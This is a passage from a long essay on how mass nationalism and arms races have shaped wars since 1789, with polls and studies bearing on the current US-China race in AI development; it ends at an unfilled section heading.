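The article quoting Hawking contained the same warning of war and had little effect, so the experiment also does not show that such warnings generally work. Musk's name or the exact wording may explain the difference, or it may be due to chance, since three articles and two statements give six comparisons. A simple explanation for the nationalist article's weak result is that all participants, including those who saw no article, had just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore could not measure the effect of first hearing about the race. It also took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

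### What polls show

More recent polls find that Americans want to stay ahead of China but don't think this justifies haste. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults in September. Most said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop. These answers are consistent if people believe, like Amodei, that the country can slow down and still lead. People would also be likely to give both answers if they had not been asked to choose between slowing down and staying ahead.

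When pollsters make people choose between caution and speed in AI development, large majorities choose caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach. In that poll, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it sound patriotic as well as safe.

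Americans also rank competition with China below several other aims. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competition, but about half of them still thought AI was developing too fast.

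Americans do worry about foreign AI, however. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank funded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, only 15 percent were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). Nearly nine in ten thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the country with AI within 20 years, Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports. Many people seem to doubt that America is safely ahead and to see the rivalry as dangerous, yet still reject the conclusion that AI companies should hurry.

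The preference for caution extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants in seven countries compared possible AI regulations. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Participants in China also leaned toward safety, but that result was not statistically significant. The experiment varied the policies but not the arguments for them, so it cannot show how people would respond to a warning about a rival.

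The appeal may be more effective with legislators, who hear it from lobbyists while they are deciding on a rule. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that several senators then made the same link. The senators may already have held this view, since Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had warned in June 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI.

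## What mass nationalism has done since 1789

Before 1789 most Europeans had little reason to care how their nation compared with others. They owed taxes and obedience to a monarch, who might rule people speaking half a dozen languages. Over the next century and a half, many Europeans came to care enough about a nation to vote, pay taxes and die for it. This was mass nationalism, meaning nationalism held by much of a population and mobilised through schools, the press, parties and conscription. It gave governments much more power, which they used for good and bad purposes.

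### How nationalism became a mass force

In *Nations and Nationalism since 1780* (1990), the historian Eric Hobsbawm notes that about half the people of France spoke no French in 1789. When Italy unified in 1861, perhaps 2.5 percent of Italians used Italian in daily life. In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), Eugen Weber argues that many French villagers began to think of themselves as French only between 1870 and 1914, when railways, compulsory schooling and military service reached them.

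The philosopher Ernest Gellner attributed the change to industrialization. In an agrarian society, a peasant could live a whole life among people who spoke the same dialect. A factory or office worker has to follow written instructions, change jobs and deal with strangers, which requires a standard language and several years of school. Only a state can run a school system that large, so people whose language differs from the state's are at a disadvantage. They can assimilate or demand a state of their own. Gellner concluded in *Nations and Nationalism* (1983) that nationalism creates nations, and not the other way round. His theory is hard to reconcile with the Serbian and Greek revolts against the Ottoman Empire in the early nineteenth century, when neither people had much industry.

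Benedict Anderson put more weight on print. In *Imagined Communities* (1983), he describes how printers sold as many Latin books as the educated would buy, then turned to the languages ordinary people read. To reach enough customers, they printed in a few standard forms, each understood by speakers of many dialects. Newspaper readers then knew that thousands of strangers were reading the same news on the same morning, and could imagine sharing a community with them. Anderson's theory can explain nationalism in places without factories, including the independence movements of Spanish America. But few people there could read, and print also held together religious movements that crossed borders, so the theory does not explain why people became loyal to the nation in particular.

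Hobsbawm was more interested in what governments gained. As more men got the vote, rulers could no longer rely on habit or the church to keep them obedient, and socialists were competing for their support. Officials responded with flags, anthems, monuments and national holidays, many of which they presented as older than they were. France made 14 July its national day only in 1880. His account fits the decades before 1914 well, but governments have also invented traditions that nobody cared about. Anthony Smith argued in *The Ethnic Origins of Nations* (1986) that the successful traditions drew on myths and memories that people already shared.

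In "Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power" (1993), the political scientist Barry Posen argues that governments taught nationalism because it produced better soldiers, and that they copied one another for fear of defeat. On this account, rivalry between states was both a cause and a result of mass nationalism.

### Larger armies

The French Revolution set the example that other governments copied. On 11 July 1792, with Prussia joining Austria's war against France, the Legislative Assembly declared the fatherland in danger. On 23 August 1793, its successor, the National Convention, decreed the *levée en masse*, which required the whole population to serve the war effort until the enemy had left French soil. Young men were to fight, married men to make weapons and carry supplies, women to sew tents and work in hospitals, and the old to preach hatred of kings in public squares.

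The historian John Lynn estimates that the French army reached about 750,000 men in 1794, compared with about 340,000 under Louis XIV a century earlier. The population had been perhaps a quarter smaller under Louis. The revolutionaries roughly doubled the largest army of the old monarchy, which is impressive but less of a break with the past than the legend suggests.

Most of the new soldiers did not volunteer. An earlier attempt to raise 300,000 men had set off a civil war in the Vendée, in western France, and young men all over the country hid or deserted. A law of 1798 made conscription permanent for single men aged 20 to 25, though a man with money could pay somebody else to go. Nationalism motivated some of the troops and gave the state a justification for forcing men to serve, but the state still needed police to fill the ranks.

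Battles grew with the armies. David Bell's *The First Total War* (2007) points out that few battles before 1790 involved more than 100,000 men. About 300,000 fought at Wagram in 1809, and 500,000 at Leipzig in 1813, where 150,000 were killed or wounded. The demographer Jacques Houdaille estimated that about 900,000 French soldiers died in Napoleon's wars.

Prussia, which Napoleon had crushed in 1806, adopted universal military service in 1814. By 1914 most continental powers had some form of it, along with railways to move the men. France called up more than three million in 17 days that August.

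### Wars that were harder to end

National governments found it harder to give up territory than eighteenth-century kings did, because kings did not have to explain the loss to voters. In September 1870, the Prussians and their German allies captured Napoleon III and a whole French army at Sedan. An eighteenth-century war might have ended there, but politicians in Paris proclaimed a republic, raised new armies and fought for another five months. The Germans then annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, and French nationalists made sure that schoolchildren remembered the loss.

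The First World War is the clearest example of the problem. In July 1917 a majority of the Reichstag, the German parliament, voted for a peace without forced annexations. Nationalists responded by founding the German Fatherland Party, a mass party that campaigned for victory. It wanted to divide Belgium, take French industrial areas and rule the Baltic lands for German settlement (1914-1918-online, *German Fatherland Party*). It soon had between 300,000 and perhaps 800,000 members. The Pan-German League had campaigned for radical war aims since 1914, and Hofmeister (2016, *Pan-German League*) finds that this helped radicalise the German right.

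A government that has told its people they are fighting for national survival, and has lost a million of them, will struggle to present a return to the old borders as a success. But nationalism was not the only obstacle to compromise, since generals on both sides still expected to win. The Thirty Years' War lasted three decades in the seventeenth century without mass nationalism, and in 1815, after two decades of people's war, the victorious monarchs gave France a fairly mild peace. The evidence that nationalism enlarged armies is therefore better than the evidence that it prolonged wars.

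### The German navy laws and the navy leagues

The naval race between Britain and Germany was a competition in advanced technology that depended on public support. Britain had the largest navy in the world and imported much of its food. The British public believed in the two-power standard, the principle that the Royal Navy should be stronger than the next two navies combined.

According to the historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, wanted two German capital ships for every three British ones, enough for a fair chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. He expected that Britain would then have to treat Germany as an equal in world politics. Navy laws of 1898 and 1900 fixed the programme years in advance. A law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and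 one of 1908 raised this to four for the next four years.

The Reichstag had to approve naval spending, and it had refused Kaiser Wilhelm II most of the ships he asked for in the mid-1890s, so Tirpitz needed public support. The German Navy League, founded in 1898 and partly funded by the government, organised popular support for a bigger fleet, according to German History in Documents and Images. The Manawatu Standard's *German Navy League* (1910) reported from Berlin that the league had 1,031,339 members in April 1910. Most of them belonged through affiliated clubs, and the league had only about 330,000 individual members in 1914. That was still far more than the other nationalist leagues had. Eley (2009) gives about 20,000 for the Pan-German League and 40,000 for the Colonial Society.

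The British Navy League, founded in 1894, was older but much smaller, with 14,000 members in 1901 (Fleming 2016, *The Imperial Maritime League*). It taught schoolchildren about sea power and started the annual celebration of Trafalgar Day. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* describes how it sent election candidates "test questions" to extract promises of naval spending. In 1908 members who found it too timid set up the Imperial Maritime League, one of whose founders thought peace agreements violated "biological law". The new league had perhaps 900 subscribers in its first year.

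Membership in such leagues is a poor measure of belief, because people joined for entertainment and prestige as well as ideology. Fleming doubts that the smaller league converted many Britons. Far more people watched ship launches and fleet reviews, which governments and newspapers turned into national spectacles. 1914-1918-online argues that these displays kept public hostility alive even after Britain had effectively won the race.

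### The Dreadnought and the scare of 1909

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. With ten heavy guns and turbine engines, it made every existing battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard reference book, rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. Once such ships existed, Britain's large stock of older battleships protected the country less, and a rival could hope to catch up.

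For the next two years British naval intelligence studied how fast Germany could build. The heavy guns and their mountings were the slowest part of a dreadnought to build, and in Germany they came mainly from the Krupp works at Essen. British officers who visited Essen saw huge new workshops going up. By 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, believed Germany could soon start eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty thought Britain could manage six.

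This was only an estimate of capacity until October 1908, when a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships that it was not due to order until the following April. The British naval attaché confirmed the story. In February 1909 Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers, went to Danzig to investigate. When the Schichau shipyard turned him away, he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw workers building the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp was buying about as much nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, as the main British arms companies together used in a year.

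The Admiralty inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had advocated lower spending when he took office, but he now demanded more dreadnoughts, and the admirals threatened to resign if they did not get them. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip". George Wyndham, a Conservative in opposition, supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government agreed to start four ships at once and four more if necessary, and eventually ordered all eight. Churchill, who had opposed the increase, later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six, the economisers had offered four, and they "finally compromised on eight", as Hamilton (2017) recounts.

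### How the forecast compared with what Germany built

Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, compares the Admiralty's fears with the German fleet of spring 1912:

| Estimate | German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| Expected under the published programme | 13 |
| Admiralty forecast after the reports of early building | 17 |
| Highest number the Admiralty thought possible | 21 |
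| Actual number | 10 |

Britain expected to have 18 by then without the extra ships, so on the worst forecast it would have fallen behind. Germany actually had little more than half that number.

The reports were accurate. At the end of March 1909, Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that he had promised the two contracts early, but said he had done so to get a better price. Schichau had started work to avoid dismissing its workers. The inference about completion dates was wrong. British visitors had seen the splendid factories but not the delays. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, partly because the navy kept changing designs and partly because the company that made nearly all the armour plate was usually late.

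McKenna began to correct the forecast within two weeks of giving it. According to Hansard (1911), the record of debates in Parliament, he recalled that on 29 March 1909 he passed on a German assurance that there would not be 13 ships before the end of 1912. He also explained that he had misread the German budget, taking larger first payments as a sign of faster building when the new ships just cost more. The slogan was already famous by the time of the correction. Even The Spectator (1909) had called the government's calculations "so confused and so tentative" that it would not attempt to go into them.

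Seligmann makes a strong case against some historians' suspicion that the Admiralty exaggerated on purpose to get a bigger budget. McKenna risked his career, and naval officers repeated the same claims in private letters and internal papers as late as 1913. The Admiralty was also sometimes careful about self-interested sources. When H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British gun factory, warned of Krupp's expansion, Captain Henry Jackson, the controller of the navy, asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". But the Admiralty relied heavily on Dawson, whose company also sold guns and ships, and seems to have trusted him because he had been a naval officer.

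Sincere officials can therefore produce a false alarm from true reports if they assume the worst at each step. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, defended such assumptions by saying that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". The British did have some reason to distrust Tirpitz's assurances about when the ships would be ready, because he had previously denied ordering ships early.

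The four extra ships of 1909 were also useful. 1914-1918-online counts 45 British dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction in 1914, against 26 German ones. Britain's lead in finished ships was narrower, about 29 to 22, and would have been 25 to 22 without the extra four. The forecast that led to their purchase was wrong, but many British admirals were glad of the ships five years later. The forecast also helped convince both publics that the other country was an enemy.

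Other campaigners copied the method. An Air League formed in Britain in 1909 warned that the country "lags behind" in the race to conquer the air. Germany's Army League cited the Navy League as its model. It warned in its appeal that the peacetime armies of France and Russia had about 700,000 more men than those of Germany and Austria-Hungary (German History in Documents and Images, *The Nationalists Mobilize on Behalf of the Army*, 1912).

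### The outbreak of war in 1914

Hamilton calls the naval race the main underlying force that led Britain and Germany to war. According to 1914-1918-online, diplomats had learned to set the race aside and it did not cause the decision for war, but it had created distrust, and Germany's defeat in it added to German leaders' panic about their country's place in the world. The second account fits July 1914 better, because the crisis began in the Balkans and German generals were worried mainly about the Russian army.

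Nationalism mattered more directly in the Balkans. Gavrilo Princip, who shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, was a Bosnian Serb who wanted the South Slavs to leave the empire and unite. Austria-Hungary's rulers were not nationalists themselves. They governed about a dozen peoples, and they attacked Serbia partly to stop nationalist movements that they feared would break up the empire.

Fewer people in France and Germany welcomed war in 1914 than historians once suggested when they described cheering crowds in every capital. For a 1977 book on how the French entered the war, Jean-Jacques Becker read notes that schoolteachers had made at the time. In the department of Charente, 57 percent of the reactions to mobilisation were unfavourable, 20 percent calm and 23 percent enthusiastic. The mood had improved by the time the men left, but it was more resolute than joyful. In *The Spirit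 of 1914* (2000), Jeffrey Verhey found that the enthusiastic crowds in Germany consisted largely of students and the urban middle class. In the last week of July, hundreds of thousands of Germans had joined demonstrations against war.

The same people then went to fight. The German Social Democrats, who had organised the demonstrations, voted for war loans on 4 August because they believed Russia was the aggressor. Mass nationalism made most people willing to fight a war that their government described as defensive, though it apparently did not make them want one. Every government described the war as defensive. The historian Antoine Prost estimated that about 10 million soldiers died.

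### Fascism and the Second World War

Fascists took nationalism to an extreme by putting the nation above every individual right and treating war as a sign of national health. They rejected the principle that other nations have an equal claim to govern themselves. Benito Mussolini gained followers by complaining that Italy's allies had cheated it of territory in 1919. Adolf Hitler gained followers by promising to undo the Treaty of Versailles, the peace settlement that had reduced Germany's land and army.

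National grievance alone does not explain Hitler's success. Germans resented the Treaty of Versailles throughout the 1920s, yet the Nazis won only 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928. They won 37 percent in July 1932, after the Depression put millions out of work. Hitler's aims also went beyond nationalism as most Germans understood it. He saw history as a struggle between races and wanted to conquer eastern Europe for German settlers and destroy the Jews, including those who had fought for Germany in the First World War.

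Ian Kershaw's research on German opinion under the Nazis suggests that most people were anxious, not eager, when war came in 1939. Hitler needed their obedience more than their enthusiasm, and he controlled the police and the press. In Japan, officers who claimed to act for the emperor and nation seized Manchuria in 1931 without waiting for the government's approval, and the conquest's popularity made it hard for civilian leaders to reverse. Gerhard Weinberg, in *A World at Arms* (1994), estimates that the Second World War killed about 60 million people. The dead included some six million Jews murdered by the Nazis and their collaborators.

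### Ethnic expulsion

The belief that every nation should have its own state can make a minority on the wrong side of a border look like a mistake to correct. The sociologist Michael Mann argues in *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005) that the idea of rule by the people increases the danger to minorities once politicians define "the people" as one ethnic group. Hereditary monarchs had less need for their subjects to be alike.

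In 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed on a compulsory exchange covering about 1.2 million Orthodox Christians and almost 400,000 Muslims. They used religion to decide who belonged where, so some of the "Greeks" spoke Turkish and some of the "Turks" spoke Greek. After 1945 governments in eastern Europe drove out 12 to 14 million Germans, with Allied approval for much of it. R. M. Douglas estimates in *Orderly and Humane* (2012) that at least 500,000 died. The partition of India in 1947 displaced at least 12 million people, and estimates of the dead range from 200,000 to two million.

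Rulers also expelled peoples before nationalism. Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, the descendants of converted Muslims, from 1609. Nationalism added a reason to expel a minority even when it shared the state's religion and paid its taxes.

### Self-government and resistance to conquest

The same idea freed a large part of the world from foreign rule. Poles kept a national movement going for more than a century after their neighbours divided up the country, and regained a state in 1918. Nationalists in Asia and Africa used the principle against the Europeans who had taught it, asking why only Europeans should govern themselves. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, many of them former colonies. The world wars weakened the empires, but colonial officials would probably have stayed longer if organised national movements had not made their rule so expensive.

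Self-government can save lives. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed between two and three million people. The economist Amartya Sen observed that independent India had no famine on that scale. He credited elections and a free press, through which people can punish a government that lets them starve. By the same reasoning, independence without democracy offers less protection. Many new states soon became dictatorships, and in some of them the nationalist movement that had won independence became the only legal party.

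John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that free government was nearly impossible in a country of several nationalities, because citizens who could not read the same newspapers could not form a common opinion. Switzerland and India are major exceptions, but his argument helps explain why democrats and nationalists were so often the same people in the nineteenth century.

National loyalty has also made conquest harder. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939, Stalin set up a puppet government and expected Finnish workers to support it. Finland had fought a bitter civil war between left and right only 21 years earlier, yet both sides resisted the invasion. The country lost territory but kept its independence. Vietnamese nationalists outlasted France and then the United States. In 2022, Ukrainians, including many whose first language was Russian, fought off Russia's attempt to take Kyiv. The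 prospect of such resistance may also deter some invasions, a benefit that would not appear in a count of wars.

### Welfare states and public goods

The philosopher David Miller argues in *On Nationality* (1995) that people pay taxes for strangers more willingly if they see them as fellow members of their nation. The history of the welfare state gives this some support. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance in 1883 partly to win German workers' loyalty to the new empire. Britain planned its post-war welfare state during the Second World War, when rich and poor were both living with bombing and rationing. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), find that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they had conscripted a mass army, because voters thought the rich should pay more if young men had to fight.

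"Tribe or Nation?" (2004), by the economist Edward Miguel, compares a rural district in Kenya with one in Tanzania. Colonial officials had drawn the border between the two countries with little regard for the peoples living there. After independence, Tanzania's government promoted Swahili and a shared national history in its schools, while Kenyan politicians favoured their own ethnic groups. Ethnically mixed communities raised less money for schools than uniform ones in the Kenyan district, but about as much in the Tanzanian one. Two districts are a small sample, and Tanzania's socialist government differed from Kenya's in other ways, but it is hard to see why those differences would have helped mixed communities in particular.

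Surveys of richer countries point the other way. Moses Shayo (2009) found that in most advanced democracies, people who identified more strongly with their nation tended to want less redistribution. One explanation is that poor voters who identify mainly with their nation identify less with their class. Shared nationality may therefore help a country set up common institutions without increasing support for taxing the rich.

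### Sputnik and national prestige

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It weighed 84 kilograms and did little except send a radio signal, but it alarmed the American public, both because the rocket that launched it could also carry a warhead and because Americans had assumed that they led the world in technology. President Dwight Eisenhower was less alarmed. Secret flights by U-2 spy planes had given him some idea of the Soviet missile programme, though he could not say so publicly.

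Congress and the administration acted within a year. In 1958 they created the space agency NASA and the defence research agency now known as DARPA, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million in a single year. American scientists had long been asking for such money, and they got it because of the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Much of it went into education and basic research that would have been worth paying for without that rivalry.

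Prestige also influenced government spending. In April 1961, days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, President John F. Kennedy asked for a space programme that would produce dramatic results and that the United States could win. The answer was a Moon landing, which cost about $25 billion. In a recorded meeting in 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" apart from beating the Soviets. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at over 4 percent in 1966 and was already falling when astronauts reached the Moon in 1969.

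The public was less enthusiastic about the Moon programme than politicians supposed. The historian Roger Launius found that through most of the 1960s fewer than half of Americans thought it was worth its cost. The programme is still the best example of national competition producing a great achievement without a war, although it took place alongside a nuclear arms race that used similar rockets.

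### Whether nationalism caused the wars or leaders used it

In a 1973 history of the German Empire, Hans-Ulrich Wehler argued that its ruling class used the navy and colonies to distract people from demands for democracy. The government's money for the Navy League fits this view. But if the aim was to win over the workers, it failed, since the Social Democrats became the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912. Eley disputed the idea of manipulation from above in *Reshaping the German Right* (1980), showing that many activists in the leagues were middle-class men who resented the old elite and attacked the government for weakness.

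Germany may not have been exceptional, either. 1914-1918-online points out that if militarism means the power of soldiers over civilian government, Serbia before 1914 was more militarist than Germany. Comparisons like this help, as do statistical tests across many wars, but historians still cannot test whether calmer newspaper coverage would have changed the outcome of July 1914.

The two explanations can be combined, because leaders who stir up nationalism can lose control of it. When the chancellor began to doubt the naval programme, Tirpitz argued that the political coalition behind the fleet would react unpredictably if Germany gave up the naval race. In 1911 the foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, encouraged the Pan-German League to demand territory in Morocco so that he could bargain harder with France. When he settled for a piece of the Congo instead, the nationalists he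 had encouraged called it a humiliation, and the colonial secretary resigned in protest.

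## Whether nationalism and arms races lead to war

Historians cannot test whether war would still have broken out in 1914 with less nationalism or smaller navies, so political scientists compare many countries and many wars. But hostility between two countries can produce nationalism, arming and war all at once, which makes it hard to tell whether nationalism and arming help cause war or are only symptoms of the hostility. Malešević (2011), in *Nationalism, war and social cohesion*, describes scholars as divided between those who think strong national attachments cause war and those who think war produces them.

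### Which kinds of nationalism might cause war

In the early 1990s most scholars took it for granted that nationalism caused wars, and few had examined how. Van Evera (1994), in *Hypotheses on Nationalism and War*, proposed 21 hypotheses and left them for others to test. Some concern a nation's aims. He suggests that war is more likely when many nations lack a state of their own, or when a nation tries to annex the places where its people live abroad, claims a right to rule other nations, or oppresses minorities at home.

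Other hypotheses concern what people believe. Nationalists praise their own nation too highly, deny its past crimes, and belittle other nations or accuse them of plots. Van Evera thinks denial is probably the most common of these habits. People who believe their nation has never harmed its neighbours take the neighbours' complaints for malice and respond with hostility, which the neighbours take as further proof of bad character. This works like Jervis's spiral, except that false history, rather than weapons, drives the hostility.

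Governments spread nationalist myths most when their right to rule is in doubt or when they demand great sacrifices. Van Evera therefore worries more about governments that need some popular consent but serve a narrow elite than about dictators who can rule by force alone. A free press and independent universities can correct the myths, if journalists and scholars see that as part of their job.

He forecast that nationalism would pose little danger in Western Europe and much more in the former Soviet Union, and noted that the border between Russia and Ukraine left members of both nations on each side. The forecast has held up well, but this does not show which of the 21 hypotheses made it accurate.

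By these standards, the United States and China are not an especially dangerous pair. Both have states, and neither claims land where the other's people live. Taiwan is the main difficulty for this assessment. Van Evera listed Chinese nationalism among those that accept having some of their people outside the state, which fits the Chinese communities of Southeast Asia better than it fits Beijing's claim to Taiwan. His hypotheses about nationalist myths are more relevant to AI, because a false claim that a rival has hostile plans is a form of threat inflation.

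In "Nationalism and the Marketplace of Ideas" (1996), Jack Snyder and Karen Ballentine question whether a free press is enough to restrain nationalism. They compare public debate to a market, where good ideas drive out bad ones only if competition works. Competition often fails in a country that has just become more democratic, because a few politicians or owners may control the main media, each ethnic group may follow only its own newspapers, and journalists may have little practice in checking claims. In Weimar Germany, for example, the nationalist press owner Alfred Hugenberg supplied many provincial papers with their news. Snyder and Ballentine therefore wanted outsiders to support professional media that reach every group, rather than promote free speech alone.

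Their argument is about new democracies, but the American debate on AI has a similar weakness because a few companies know the most about how far ahead they are.

### Whether nationalist states start more wars

Schrock-Jacobson (2012), in *The Violent Consequences of the Nation*, tested whether nationalism leads to war, using new data on which states were nationalist, and in what way, from 1816 to 1997. Nationalism significantly increased the probability that a state would start a war, though some kinds of nationalism mattered more than others. Schrock-Jacobson attributes this to campaigns of nationalist persuasion, which provoke the countries they describe as enemies, bias military planning, create groups with an interest in war, make it easier to suppress opponents, and lead politicians to try to outdo one another's nationalism.

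The data cover almost two centuries, so the result does not depend on a handful of famous examples. But this design cannot easily establish that nationalism came before the decision to go to war. A government planning an invasion has good reason to stir up nationalism beforehand, and that nationalism would then be a sign of the coming war as much as a cause. Researchers may also notice nationalism more readily in countries they know went to war.

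### The football comparison

The political scientist Andrew Bertoli got around the problem by studying qualification for the football World Cup. Many countries qualify by finishing high enough in a group. If one country qualifies with 15 points and another misses out with 14, luck may be the only difference between them. Narrow qualification is therefore close to random, so researchers can treat it as an experiment.

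In an early account of the study, Bertoli describes a sample of 142 countries that narrowly qualified for the World Cup or narrowly missed it between 1958 and 2010. The two groups had similar politics, economies and populations, and had been about equally aggressive beforehand. Bertoli counted the disputes in which each country openly threatened, displayed or used force. Countries that qualified became much more aggressive during the World Cup year, a difference that chance would produce less than 1 percent of the time. The effect was larger in non-democracies and in countries where football was the most popular sport.

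The qualifiers' actions were also more violent. On a scale from 1 (a threat) to 20 (starting a war), the median for qualifiers in the two years after a tournament was 15, compared with 11 for non-qualifiers. Of the disputes that qualifiers started, 72 percent aimed to change the status quo, compared with 54 percent for non-qualifiers. Bertoli repeated the comparison with 78 countries that narrowly qualified for or missed regional championships, and again the qualifiers became more aggressive.

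*Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017), Dartmouth's announcement of the published article, quotes Bertoli's conclusion that countries tend to act more aggressively after surges of sporting nationalism. The study is good evidence that qualifying caused the aggression, but weaker evidence that nationalism was the reason, because qualifying also brings foreign attention and matches against old enemies. *Sports nationalism and xenophobia* (2024) gives Bertoli's explanation some support by linking international matches in Germany to nationalism and hostility towards immigrants.

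Bertoli counted disputes because wars between states are too rare for such a test, but most disputes never become wars. A few weeks of excitement also differ from the lasting loyalty that schools and armies taught before 1914. The same excitement can reduce violence within a country. African countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations had less conflict over the next six months than those that narrowly missed.

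### Family and friends

Kathleen Powers, in *Nationalisms in International Politics* (2022), argues that scholars have paid too much attention to how strongly people feel about their nation and too little to what they think it is. Some nationalists see their compatriots as a family whose members should be alike, while others see them as equals who, like friends, owe one another fair treatment. According to Henshall, in *Shades of red, white and blue*, Powers found that nationalism based on unity made people see greater threats abroad and support disproportionate force. Nationalism based on equality made people less militaristic, perhaps because they extended the habit of fairness to foreigners.

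Much of this evidence comes from survey experiments on Americans. Such experiments can show that a description of the nation changes what people say soon afterwards, but not that an identity learned over a lifetime has the same effect, or that a president would act on the resulting opinions. Powers also used surveys from the European Union, where a sense of equality was associated with support for European cooperation but a sense of unity was not. These surveys cover ordinary political attitudes, but people who already favour cooperation may prefer to think of others as equals.

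E-International Relations' *Review* of the book objects that Powers used only two of the four kinds of relationship in the underlying psychological theory and mostly left out hierarchy. Hierarchy matters for AI because a race for "global dominance" is a contest over which nation should rank first. But national pride doesn't necessarily make foreigners seem threatening. In an article about the Olympics, Powers mentions that American students who went abroad became prouder of their own country but less afraid of other countries.

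### Rarer but larger wars after 1789

The best statistical evidence on mass nationalism concerns how deadly wars become. Cederman, Warren and Sornette (2011), in *Testing Clausewitz*, studied 118 wars that involved at least one major power between 1495 and 1997. Among wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, they found that the chance of a war reaching a given size x follows a simple rule:

P(size ≥ x) is proportional to x^(−α)

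The smaller α is, the more likely a war is to become enormous. Cederman and colleagues estimate that α was 0.65 before 1789 and 0.35 afterwards. With these values, a war that reached 10,000 battle deaths had about a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a million if it began before 1789, and about a 1 in 5 chance if it began later. Their list of wars fits this fairly well. Among wars that killed at least 10,000 soldiers, two of the 53 that began before 1789 killed more than a million, compared with five of the 19 that began later.

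The change was so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it most probably happened between 1780 and 1790. It still appeared when Cederman and colleagues divided the deaths by world population or by output per person, so neither population growth nor industrial wealth seems to explain it. Heavy industry also transformed warfare much later. Cederman and colleagues suggest that mobilisation reinforces itself, because each soldier one country calls up makes it easier for the enemy's government to persuade its next recruit, and that nationalism made recruits easier to persuade on both sides.

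They could not observe this process directly because they had no data on the order in which countries mobilised during a war. A single change around 1789 could also reflect something else that spread at the same time, such as better tax collection. But they found the same pattern of war sizes in Europe, Asia and the Middle East after 1816, and any other explanation would have to account for the pattern in all three regions.

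The list does not support the idea that nationalism made large wars more frequent. The 53 earlier wars amount to one every five or six years, and the 19 later ones to one every 11. Other changes could have hidden an effect of nationalism on frequency, since there were fewer independent powers to fight by 1900. Still, mass nationalism is most clearly responsible for making wars grow much larger once they start.

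### Wallace and his critics

In 1979 Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre uses, published a study that seemed to settle whether arms races lead to war. Wallace looked at 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and found that almost all those that became wars had followed an arms race.

Other scholars objected to how Wallace counted. He had divided the world wars into many separate wars between pairs of countries, so that 1914 alone supplied several examples of an arms race followed by war. Paul Diehl counted again in 1983, treating such wars as single events and measuring arms races differently. Most of the effect disappeared:

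| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Susan Sample reopened the question in 1997 when she found that many disputes in which an arms race had apparently not led to war were followed within five years by a war between the same countries. When she allowed for this and for other causes of war, arms races again appeared to make war more likely. But among major powers, the pattern held only before 1945. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, though there have since been too few great powers, and too few wars between them, for anyone to learn much about the period from statistics.

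All these studies started with disputes and examined which became wars. If arms races also cause disputes, or deter them, this sample misses part of their effect. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) therefore started with pairs of countries that regarded each other as rivals, whether or not they were in a dispute. They counted an arms race when both countries increased their military spending or personnel by at least 8 percent a year for three years. Disputes and wars were both more common after arms races.

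### Arming because war seems likely

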